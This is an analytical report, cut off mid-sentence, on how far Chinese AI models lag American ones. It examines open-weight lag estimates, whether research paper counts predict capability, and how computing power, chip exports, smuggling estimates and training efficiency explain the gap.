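In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published on December 3, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) gives the most recent estimate of Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag, 93 days. He used the Progress Index, a different Artificial Analysis scale, because the benchmarks in the Intelligence Index change from one version to the next. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 points, level with Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 93 days earlier. The leader on December 3, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

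According to Raschka's figures for earlier models, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 when their weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days by December 3 because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model.

Any measure of the lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, then drops suddenly. Estimates made on release day therefore show the shortest lag, and averages over many days, like Epoch AI's, are longer. Raschka also dates models by when their weights come out. People could use Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days before that, and counting from then would make its lag at launch 52 days instead of 64.

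Kimi K3.1 Pro is too new for Epoch AI's September data, but its lag on the ECI can be roughly estimated from Kimi K3's. If Kimi K3's weights came out on July 27, as planned, Raschka's 95-day gap began on April 23, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. On the ECI, an American model had passed Kimi K3's level seven weeks before that. If the same seven-week difference applies to Kimi K3.1 Pro, it would have been nearly five months behind on the ECI in early December. The range at the start of this section runs from Raschka's three months to this rougher estimate of five.

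Raschka also found that Chinese companies lead among open-weight models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the best closed models, so it trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro by about three months.

In late November, several reports suggested that the gap could widen again. The headline of Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (2026) gives a possible lag of up to nine months. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot's major releases usually come six months apart, but that the company expects this to become 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad.

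These forecasts depend on what Washington does next, and they don't contradict Raschka's measurement. A nine-month lag is possible, because a model three months behind at launch will be nine months behind after half a year if no better Chinese model replaces it, and 15 months behind after a full year. But Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai also release strong models, so China's lag would grow that much only if all of them slowed down together.

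### Models that outsiders can't test

All these estimates compare models by the date on which outsiders could use them. Companies have their models earlier than that, and sometimes never release them. If each country's leading company keeps a new model to itself for a while, the lag between what the companies actually have is:

true lag = measured lag + American holding time − Chinese holding time

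If American companies wait three months to release a finished model and Chinese companies wait one, a four-month lag between release dates is really a six-month lag. If both wait equally long, the measured lag is correct.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Anthropic's employees could use a version of it from February 24, 2026. The company announced it on April 7 but did not release it to the public. scaling01 estimated its ECI score at 161, with a 90% range of 158 to 166. No public model reached that level until GPT-5.5 Pro on April 23, so Anthropic's staff may have had such a model two months before the public did.

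Including Mythos Preview adds only nine days to Kimi K3's lag, because American capability would have passed Kimi K3's level on February 24 instead of March 5. It matters more for estimating how long China will need to reach the current American frontier. scaling01 extended the trend of Chinese models and estimated that one would match Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. Kimi K3 was about five months behind in July, but on that forecast China would still have needed eight more months to reach a level that Anthropic already had.

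CAISI had access to the unreleased Mythos Preview, so its GLM-5.2 report includes a rare measured comparison between that model and a Chinese one. On the browser vulnerability test, Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. But Mythos Preview was only about two points ahead of GPT-5.5 on PortBench, which is within the margin of error, and slightly behind it on another set of security challenges. Mythos Preview therefore widened the American lead a great deal on browser vulnerabilities but not much elsewhere.

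Much less is known about what Chinese companies hold back. They must also have new models before they announce them, but no published evidence shows for how long. Scaling01 suspects that American companies wait longer, because they do more safety testing and face legal uncertainty over models with dangerous capabilities. If so, the public record makes China look closer than it is, perhaps by a month or two. But a Chinese company that saw a strategic advantage in secrecy could keep its best model private, which would make China look further behind than it is. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that part of what Chinese models can do derives from American models and chips, so a lag measured today doesn't show how quickly China would progress if American companies slowed down.

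## What happens when paper counts are tested as a predictor?

Paper counts predict notable models in some simple tests but not in others, depending heavily on which places the test includes and how long a delay it allows between papers and models. Nobody appears to have published the most direct test, which would compare many countries and relate their frontier capability to papers, compute and investment together.

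### Ranking three places, then four

To calculate a rank correlation, take each place's rank by papers minus its rank by notable models, call the difference d, and square it. With n places:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

The table applies this to Stanford HAI's paper shares for 2024 and notable models for 2025.

| | Rank by papers | Rank by models | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
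| China | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Europe | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| United States | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The squares add up to 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. Places with more papers tended to have fewer models, the opposite of the prediction. Stanford HAI's revised model counts don't change the order or the result.

This is very weak evidence. Three places can be ranked in only six orders, and half of those give a correlation of −0.5 or lower, so a random ranking would have a 50% chance of doing the same. Even perfect agreement would occur by chance one time in six.

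India's model count is less certain. Stanford HAI's chart for 2025 omits India, though it includes places with a single notable model. The chart covers only selected places, so India could have had one or two, but it probably ranked below Europe. India's largest models trained from scratch, Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B, came out only in 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026). Their developer had based its previous model on one from the French company Mistral.

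India ranks third in papers and fourth in models, so the squared rank differences add up to 12 and the correlation is 1 − 72/60 = −0.2. But India's share of papers is only 0.3 percentage points above the American share. If the two countries swapped places in the paper ranking, the correlation would be +0.4.

The United States and India swap places in Hung's figures for 2025, which give them 12.0% and 9.8% of papers. If the United States also passed the EU, which has 12.4%, the correlation would rise to +0.8. Differences this small are well within the uncertainty of the data, so a comparison of four places can't show whether the relationship is positive or negative.

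Ranking places by their best model instead still gives a negative correlation. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead of every Chinese model on the ECI. If Gemini 3 Pro counts as British as well as American, Europe comes second and China third, which reverses the order by papers and makes the three-place correlation −1. If it counts only as American, Europe drops to third and the correlation returns to −0.5.

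### What a longer list of countries adds

Splitting Europe into countries adds cases, which should help. Hung gives paper shares for 11 countries. Six of them have notable models in Stanford HAI's first chart for 2025: the United States, China and South Korea, in that order, then the United Kingdom, France and Canada with one each. If the other five (India, Japan, Germany, Spain and Singapore) had none, the rank correlation between paper share and number of notable models is +0.47, with tied countries given the average of their ranks.

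The correlation appears to give paper counts moderate support, but random rankings would produce one at least as strong, positive or negative, about one time in seven. It also depends entirely on the United States and China, which take the top two places on both lists. Among the other nine countries, the correlation is exactly zero. For example, India has more than three times as many papers as South Korea but no models in the chart, while South Korea has five.

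The United Arab Emirates isn't on Hung's list of leading publishers, but Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) found in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* that the country had recently produced a significant number of notable models.

Including every country in the world would make the problem worse. Suppose 100 countries publish AI papers, only the five that publish the most have a frontier model, and the other 95 tie for last place by models. The correlation is 0.378 if those five rank in the same order by papers and by models, and 0.377 if their order by models is reversed. It hardly depends on the order of the leading countries because nearly all of it comes from the difference between countries that have a frontier model and countries that don't.

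Such a correlation would still help rule countries out, since a country with almost no AI research is unlikely to build a frontier model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, finds that only a handful of countries have the compute, data, talent and capital to compete at the frontier. But most people who consult paper counts want to compare the countries in that group, and the counts are poor predictors of how those countries differ in capability.

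### Hung's test of papers over time

Comparisons within a single year may miss research whose effects take years to appear. Hung's study covers 2000 to 2025, using the OECD's paper shares from OpenAlex with fractional counting. Over those years, China's share rose from 4.9% to 35.9% and the American share fell from 27.6% to 12.0%.

China passed the United States in 2005–06. Its share of AI papers first peaked in 2009, then fell until 2016, when the two countries were about level. China's share has since climbed to its current high, but it was falling in the early 2010s, just as deep learning, the approach behind today's models, was taking over the field.

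Hung also ran Granger tests, but these compare paper shares only with other paper shares. One, for example, tests whether past American shares improve a forecast of China's share that already uses China's own past. He tested every pairing of China, the United States, the EU and India in both directions, for 12 tests in all. Past American shares helped forecast China's share (p = 0.017), and past EU shares helped forecast the American share (p = 0.039). The p-value is the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no real relationship. About 0.6 of 12 tests would be expected to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance, and neither result meets the stricter threshold of 0.0042 that corrects for this. Shares also add up to 100%, so a rise in one country's share lowers the combined share of the others.

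None of these tests measured model capability. Hung argues in his introduction that papers are a leading indicator of technological capability, but he acknowledges in his conclusion that he did not examine that link, so his study is good evidence only about who publishes.

Counting only influential papers wouldn't bring the ranking of countries closer to their ranking by models. Hung looked at papers in the top quarter for citations, adjusted for age. Among the places he studied, China had about 48% of these papers in 2025, compared with 38% of all papers, while the United States had only 13% to 14%.

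### Why a nearly twenty-year lag could fit almost anything

A defender of paper counts could reply that capability follows papers after a delay. China passed the United States in papers in 2005–06, and Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025. Those dates imply a delay of about 19 years.

But this lag comes from a single pair of events, picked after both had happened. China drew level with the United States in papers in 2016–17 and then pulled ahead a second time, so the same data fit a lag of about eight years equally well. The end date is also uncertain, since no Chinese model had matched the best American one on the ECI by September 2026.

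The start date also varies with the database. Ish, Lohn and Curriden (2019), in *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China*, searched the Scopus database for 64 AI keywords and found that China matched American output in mid-2008. For each keyword, they also measured how many years China took to reach an earlier American total. American researchers published 75 papers on neural networks in 1987, for example, and China reached that number six years later, in 1993. The average delay across all keywords reached zero in mid-2011. If R1 marks the end, the lag from papers to capability could therefore be 14, 17 or 19 years.

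The table shows how much freedom this gives. It ranks China, the EU and the United States by Hung's paper shares in different years and compares each ranking with the 2025 order by notable models, which was the United States, China, then the EU.

| Delay | Year of papers | Order by papers | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2025 | China, EU, US | −0.5 |
| 5 years | 2020 | China, US, EU | +0.5 |
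| 10 years | 2015 | EU, China, US | −1 |
| 15 years | 2010 | China, EU, US | −0.5 |
| 20 years | 2005 | US, EU, China | +0.5 |
| 25 years | 2000 | EU, US, China | −0.5 |

Someone who chooses the delay after seeing the results can report either a fairly strong positive relationship or a perfect negative one. The correlation also doesn't peak around one delay, as we would expect if research took a typical number of years to affect models.

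A fixed 19-year lag at least makes testable predictions. The EU published more AI papers than the United States in 2000, so it should have had better models in 2019, but the leading language models that year, such as OpenAI's GPT-2, were American. China's share of papers fell between 2009 and 2016, so its models should lose ground between 2028 and 2035, which few people who cite China's papers as an early signal seem to expect.

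It is also unclear how papers from 2006 would improve a model built in 2025. The people who later taught today's engineers may have learned from them. Ish and colleagues offer some support for this explanation, having found that Chinese researchers concentrated more heavily than American ones on neural networks, the basis of modern AI. But the explanation depends on the papers' topics, which a total doesn't show.

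### Papers and benchmarks grow at different speeds

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, studied how papers and model performance have grown over several decades. They treat AI research as a production process, in the way economists describe a factory:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, such as papers, patents or benchmark performance. K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of working computer scientists and systems analysts, and A is productivity, which covers everything else that affects output. The exponent α sets how strongly output responds to computing power.

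Douglas and Verstyuk took α from national accounts rather than fitting it to data on AI progress. In American research and development, about 80% of the value that firms add goes to employees. Under standard economic assumptions, this makes the exponent 0.8 for labor and 0.2 for compute. Doubling compute then multiplies output by 2^0.2, an increase of about 15%, while doubling the number of researchers raises it by 74%.

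Compute doubled about every two years, so over ten years it doubled five times. With a constant workforce, output would rise by:

(2^5)^0.2 = 2

The number of papers doubled about every ten years, while benchmark measures doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. At those rates, benchmark measures multiply by 10 to 16 in the decade it takes the number of papers to double.

The exact multiple doesn't mean much, because twice the score isn't necessarily twice the ability. The broadest benchmark measure, an index that Douglas and Verstyuk built from thousands of published results, also rises when researchers add new benchmarks, and it gives more weight to popular ones. It therefore partly measures research activity, which should make it track paper counts more closely than a pure measure of capability would.

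Paper counts could still be a proxy for performance even though the two grow at different speeds. If performance reliably doubled three or four times whenever papers doubled once, one could forecast either from the other. But any two quantities that grow at steady rates show this pattern, even if they have nothing to do with each other. A more useful check is whether papers and performance depart from their trends together.

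In Douglas and Verstyuk's study, paper counts were usually above the model's predictions in the earlier decades and below them in the most recent one, while the performance measures showed the reverse pattern. Their model assumes that a constant share of all computing power is devoted to AI, but they suspect that share has grown. If they let compute grow as fast as it did for individual landmark models, their equation fits the benchmarks better but not the paper counts. Over the past decade, then, paper counts would have understated how quickly AI was improving.

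The study suggests that growth in the world's papers is a poor measure of growth in AI capability. It doesn't compare countries, so it doesn't show whether a country with more papers than its rivals will build better models. The figures for compute, employment and pay are American, while the papers and benchmark results come from researchers in many countries.

### The closest existing regressions

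A regression could answer that question by estimating how much each input contributes when the others are held constant. Several studies include parts of such a regression. *Power Couple?* (2026), a paper on AI growth and renewable energy, relates model capability to investment in the United States, China and the EU. It fits a separate line for each region to three annual observations, from 2023 to 2025. A straight line has two parameters, which leaves only one observation to test the fit. The equation doesn't include paper counts, and it was meant to set values for an economic model, not to explain why one region leads.

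Steinert (2025) covers 176 countries over ten years, but its outcomes are AI collaborations, patents and investment rather than AI models. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) includes national computing capacity and controls for differences between countries that don't change over time, but its outcome is scientific discovery. Mertens and colleagues relate capability to compute, but they compare individual models rather than countries.

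### What a sound test would need

A better test would follow many countries over many years and estimate an equation like this one:

capability = country effect + year effect + b × papers k years earlier + c × compute + d × investment + error

The country effect accounts for lasting differences such as population. The year effect accounts for worldwide progress, so a shared upward trend in papers and capability isn't mistaken for predictive power. With both effects included, b measures whether a country's models improve more than usual after its paper count rises more than usual. Researchers would have to choose the delay k before looking at the results.

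A country's capability should be measured by the score of its best general-purpose model on a scale such as the ECI. Most countries have no such model, so the test should have two stages. The first should check whether paper counts predict which countries have a model, and the second whether they predict how well those countries' models score. Otherwise the countries without models would dominate the result, as in the 100-country example. Researchers must also fix the rule for assigning models to countries in advance, because where they assign Google DeepMind's models could alone determine Europe's rank.

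Estimating the equation both with and without compute and investment would show whether paper counts predict capability only when those two are left out. Explaining the result would take further evidence, such as a change in research funding unrelated to the country's AI industry.

The final step is to test the equation on years not used to estimate it. Researchers could fit it to data up to 2022, predict 2023 to 2026, and compare the errors with those of a simple forecast that each country keeps its current position. On the ECI, the simple forecast would have been right about the leading country every year from 2023 to September 2026, so paper counts could not have predicted the leader any better. They can improve on that forecast of the leader only by predicting a change of leader in advance.

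Much of the data for a test already exists. Fattorini and colleagues cover 36 countries from 2017 to 2023, with figures for papers, notable models, private investment and supercomputers. Their overall score can't be used as the outcome because it includes papers. They also fill gaps with the median of the other countries, and a test would have to remove those values. Their computing figures come from the Top500 list of supercomputers, which leaves out many private AI clusters.

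DataHub's copy of Epoch AI's database gives each model's country and estimated training compute. Its frontier-model label can't be the outcome, because Epoch AI assigns it by compute. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) counts models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. More countries can reach that level, but it is a thousandth of the compute used in the largest training runs, so the count is better suited to the first stage of the test than to the second.

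The hardest problem is the small number of countries. If only the United States and China have models near the frontier, accounting for the year effect leaves only the difference between them in each year to explain. Annual data from 2019 to 2026 would provide eight such differences for estimating four numbers (the lasting gap between the two countries and the effects of papers, compute and investment), so almost any result would be compatible with chance.

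Researchers could get more cases from narrower fields such as speech recognition, machine translation and weather forecasting, each with its own papers and best models. These cases could show whether research tends to come before capability within a field, but they would be weaker evidence about general-purpose models, which cost far more to build.

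## How much of the difference does computing power explain?

Computing power correctly predicts that the United States leads in AI capability, while paper counts would put China first. But computing power also predicts a much larger American lead than the one that exists.

The case for computing power is that a model usually becomes more capable when its developer uses more computation to train it. That computation requires specialized chips, and American companies have most of them. Chinese researchers can publish many good ideas, but without the chips nobody in China can turn those ideas into the world's best model.

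### How much compute each country has

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* put the American share of AI compute since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%, including chips that China makes itself. The estimate comes mainly from customs records. By that estimate, the United States has about seven times as much compute as China, although China publishes more than twice as many AI papers.

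Ranking places by compute also works better than ranking them by papers. In May 2025, Epoch AI credited the United States with about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China with 15%, which left about a tenth for everyone else, including Europe. The compute ranking is therefore the United States, China, then Europe, which matches the ranking by notable models in 2025. The rank correlation is +1, compared with −0.5 for papers, but with just three places, this is only slight evidence for compute.

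The sizes fit less well than the order. Dividing Stanford HAI's first count of notable models for 2025 by each country's share of compute gives:

United States: 50 ÷ 72 = 0.7
China: 30 ÷ 10 = 3.0

China has about four times as many notable models per percentage point of compute as the United States, but the United States has about four times as many per paper. Predictions based only on papers would therefore greatly overestimate China's number of notable models, while those based only on compute would greatly underestimate it.

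*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch. It rates a group it calls the "G7+" as dominant over China in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure, but level with it in AI models. "Level" is too generous to China, whose best models are several months behind, but dominance in chips has clearly not produced equal dominance in models.

One reason may be that national totals include a lot of computing power that has little to do with frontier models. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and they also use it for their own products and rent it to other businesses.

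### Smuggled and rented chips

China's share is harder to estimate than America's. Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, or multiples of the peak speed of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out that peak speed leaves out memory and software, which also determine how useful a chip is. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch AI's figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds, because they cover only verified systems and China discloses little about the rest.

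Some of China's chips arrived illegally. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total compute. Trade records contain signs of this smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

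If 660,000 is a third of China's total, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million, so China's share would be about 12%, close to the 10% from customs records.

Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, which national totals leave out because they count chips by location. Epoch AI notes that US rules generally permit such rentals, subject to some screening. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post, Chinese customers have remote access to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026 and will have 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Adding 1 million to the 2 million inside China would cut the American advantage from about 7:1 to about 5:1.

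That forecast for 2027 now looks doubtful. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes how the US government and American AI companies acted in November 2026 against both smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

### Why China can't simply make more chips

US export controls restrict sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, therefore relies on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer that can't fit as many transistors on a chip as TSMC, Nvidia's Taiwanese supplier.

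In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's output. Huawei's flagship chip for the year has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. Together, these figures imply that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia.

The difference may grow because export controls limit China's access to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to supply their processors with data fast enough. Epoch AI forecasts that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and will get nine times as much compute out of each gigabyte. Together, these advantages mean that without foreign memory, Huawei would produce only about 1% as much compute as Nvidia.

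A change in American policy could increase China's computing power more than Huawei's efforts would. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that if the United States exported three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

Software is another obstacle. Epoch AI describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, searched developers' documentation and found only one notable laboratory, Zhipu (now Z.ai), that disclosed training on Huawei's Ascend chips. Others may train on Ascend chips without disclosing it. DeepSeek's technical reports don't mention any such training, but according to many news reports, it does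 train on them.

### What China's largest sites could train

Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, illustrates these limits. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that it has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images and worked out how much heat the units could remove, which let them estimate how much power the computers use. They then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips the buildings contain.

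That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Only two of the other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye examined probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

But 7% of Colossus 2 is still enough to train a very large model. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the site a peak speed of 1.6 × 10^20 operations a second with 8-bit numbers. Developers often train in 16-bit numbers, which halves the speed to 8 × 10^19. If a training run used all the chips and achieved 30% of that speed, 10^26 FLOP would take:

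10^26 ÷ (0.3 × 8 × 10^19) = 4.2 million seconds, or about 48 days

The 30% is an assumption, and Huawei's software problems could make the real figure lower. Even at 15%, the run would take just over three months. Colossus 2 would need three or four days at 30%. China's shortage of chips therefore doesn't rule out a single run of 10^26 FLOP, but at equal efficiency an American company could do about 14 such runs in the time Horinger would take to do one.

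### Money and the size of training runs

American companies also have far more money to buy chips. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1, according to the website *US vs China*. The difference in total spending is probably smaller, because these figures exclude Chinese state funds. They probably also exclude much of what established companies such as Alibaba and Google spend from their own revenue.

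Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China's six leading AI companies together earned about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

These differences appear in estimates of training compute for three models released in 2025. Epoch AI's database lists DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 1.5 × 10^25 and xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26. By these estimates, Grok 4 used about 33 times as much compute as Qwen3-Max and 125 times as much as R1, although the figures for Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max are speculative.

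Yet Grok 4 never held the record on the ECI. Spending the most compute on a model evidently doesn't guarantee the best one.

### The study that credits compute with 80% to 90%

The strongest statistical evidence that computing power helps explain differences in capability comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to find out why some score higher than others on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

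They estimated each model's training compute with a standard approximation:

training compute = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. They then fitted this equation:

ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log10(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

Here y is the model's score, adjusted for lucky guesses, as a fraction between 0 and 1. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which keeps predictions from exceeding 100%. The period effect captures methods that improved everyone's models over time. The developer effect captures whatever makes one company consistently more efficient than another, which is the "secret sauce" of the title. The model effect is the variation that the other terms don't explain.

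The coefficient of 0.79 means that ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. A model that scores 50% has log-odds of zero, so after a tenfold increase its score would be:

e^0.79 ÷ (1 + e^0.79) = 2.20 ÷ 3.20 = 69%

A second tenfold increase in computing power would raise it to 83%, and a third would raise it to 91%. Each increase takes ten times as much computing power as the one before and adds fewer percentage points.

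Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores. Unexplained differences between individual models account for almost half. Methods also matter. Between the first and last periods, shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5. Within a single company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th.

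The figure of 80% to 90% applies only to the best models. For the top model of each period, Mertens and colleagues added up the terms of the equation and calculated how much came from compute. The share was 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in their data for 2022–23, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in 2024–25. By their estimates, training compute rose about 5,000-fold between the two, from 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 FLOP. The increase in the exponent is 3.7, so the equation credits compute with:

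3.7 × 0.79 = 2.9

The actual improvement, from 30.2% to 84.6%, was 2.5 in log-odds. Compute alone would have produced a larger gain. Better methods added about 1.0, but GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model, which reduced the gain by 1.3.

Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without superior access to compute. Their results on efficiency support this, because Nvidia and Microsoft needed only about one-sixtieth as much compute as small developers to reach a given score, but neither had the best model.

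### How far the result applies to countries

The 5,000-fold figure is probably much too high, because the calculation doesn't start from GPT-4. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, four months before Llama 2, and was the most capable model of its time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Measured from GPT-4, compute at the frontier would have grown about 200-fold by GPT-4.5.

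The end point is also uncertain. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's training compute, and Mertens and colleagues took estimates of the model's size and training data from the website LifeArchitect.ai. The resulting figure, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a later model from a company known for its huge data centers.

To address this weakness, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates. The best model in the last period is then DeepSeek-V3, on which DeepSeek built R1. The rise from Llama 2's 30.2% to V3's 73.2% is a gain of about 1.8 in log-odds, and compute contributes 1.5 of that. Compute therefore still seems to explain about 80% of the gain.

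But this check depends on a figure for DeepSeek-V3 that is almost certainly wrong. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. It has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion at a time, and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The number of operations depends on the parameters in use:

with all parameters: 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion = 6.0 × 10^25
with the parameters in use: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24

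Mertens and colleagues list V3 at 10^25.8, which matches the figure in the first line. The figure in the second line is 18 times lower and agrees with Epoch AI's estimate for R1. With the lower figure, V3 used about four times as much compute as Llama 2, which adds about 0.47 to the log-odds. Compute would then explain roughly a quarter of the improvement instead of four-fifths.

The error makes DeepSeek, the Chinese model that matters most here, look much less efficient than it was. It doesn't overturn the whole study, because the coefficient of 0.79 comes from hundreds of models, many of which do use all their parameters. Correcting the others might change the coefficient.

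The coefficient may also be too high for large models. When Mertens and colleagues included only the 61 largest models from major developers, it fell to 0.47. At that value, ten times the compute would raise a score from 50% to about 61%, rather than 69%.

The study is also limited because it leaves out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, since nobody knows how much compute most of them use while answering. When Mertens and colleagues put them back, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, though still more than any other factor. Their data also end in March 2025, and reasoning models have set nearly every record since.

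Finally, the 80% to 90% result concerns the best models of two periods, both American. It helps explain why models improved so much between 2023 and 2025, but not directly why the best American model beats the best Chinese one released in the same month, because those two differ in compute by much less than a factor of 5,000.

### Anthropic's evidence for better methods

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations.

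Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, makes the same point in a post. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes him as saying that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Claude takes to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that McCandlish also clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. A commenter replying to that post notes that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

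If a model can reach the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, it needs less than a fifth of Grok 4's estimated compute and less than a fortieth of the figure Mertens and colleagues used for GPT-4.5.

Kaplan also compared capability with pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. More compute normally lowers this loss. The table shows some of the results for OpenAI's models, as oaoage reported them in *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the ECI.

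| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. That gap is about a year's progress at the frontier's pace since late 2024, and it came almost entirely from what OpenAI did after pretraining. GPT-4.5, which Mertens and colleagues used to show the power of scale, predicts text better than GPT-4o, o1 or o3. However, it scores 12 points below o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released two months later.

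The table shows that how a company uses its compute can matter more than the size of the pretraining run. It doesn't prove that o1 and o3 needed little compute, because reinforcement learning uses compute too.

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that better methods raise efficiency about sixfold a year. The 7.5-fold gain that Mertens and colleagues found equals about 3.5-fold a year, but it covers only progress that all developers shared. Adding companies' private improvements would bring the two estimates closer.

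A rate of sixfold a year makes it possible to check how long China's lag should be if compute were all that mattered. Qwen3-Max had an estimated 33 times less compute than Grok 4. Making up for that with better methods would take:

ln(33) ÷ ln(6) = 1.95 years

When Chinese models have passed a major American record set after GPT-4, they have done so within nine months. Even allowing for bad estimates, the lag is much shorter than the difference in compute implies. Chinese developers must have used their compute more efficiently, learned from American models, or both.

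### Compute for experiments

Separating the compute for a single training run from the compute a company uses for research makes the two views easier to reconcile. Kaplan, who credits algorithms with most of the recent progress, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers have to test new methods by training models with them, and most ideas fail. A company with more chips can test more ideas at once and at larger scales, even if training the model it releases uses only a small part of its compute.

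Scale also affects which methods are worth using. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help small models little and large ones much more. In his invented example, mixture-of-experts saves 10% in a run of 10^20 FLOP but makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. A laboratory with only enough computing power for the smaller run might test the method and reasonably give up on it.

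Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for how researchers and compute combine:

speed of progress in methods = labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

This equation has the same form as Douglas and Verstyuk's but gives compute a larger exponent, 0.45 instead of 0.2. If research compute is proportional to the national totals, the United States has 7.2 times as much as China. With equal numbers of equally good researchers, China's methods would then improve 7.2^0.45, or 2.4, times more slowly. To keep up, China would need about five times as many researchers as the United States.

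Suppose also, very generously to paper counts, that they measure research labor exactly. China then has 2.44 times as much labor as the United States, and its speed relative to the American one is:

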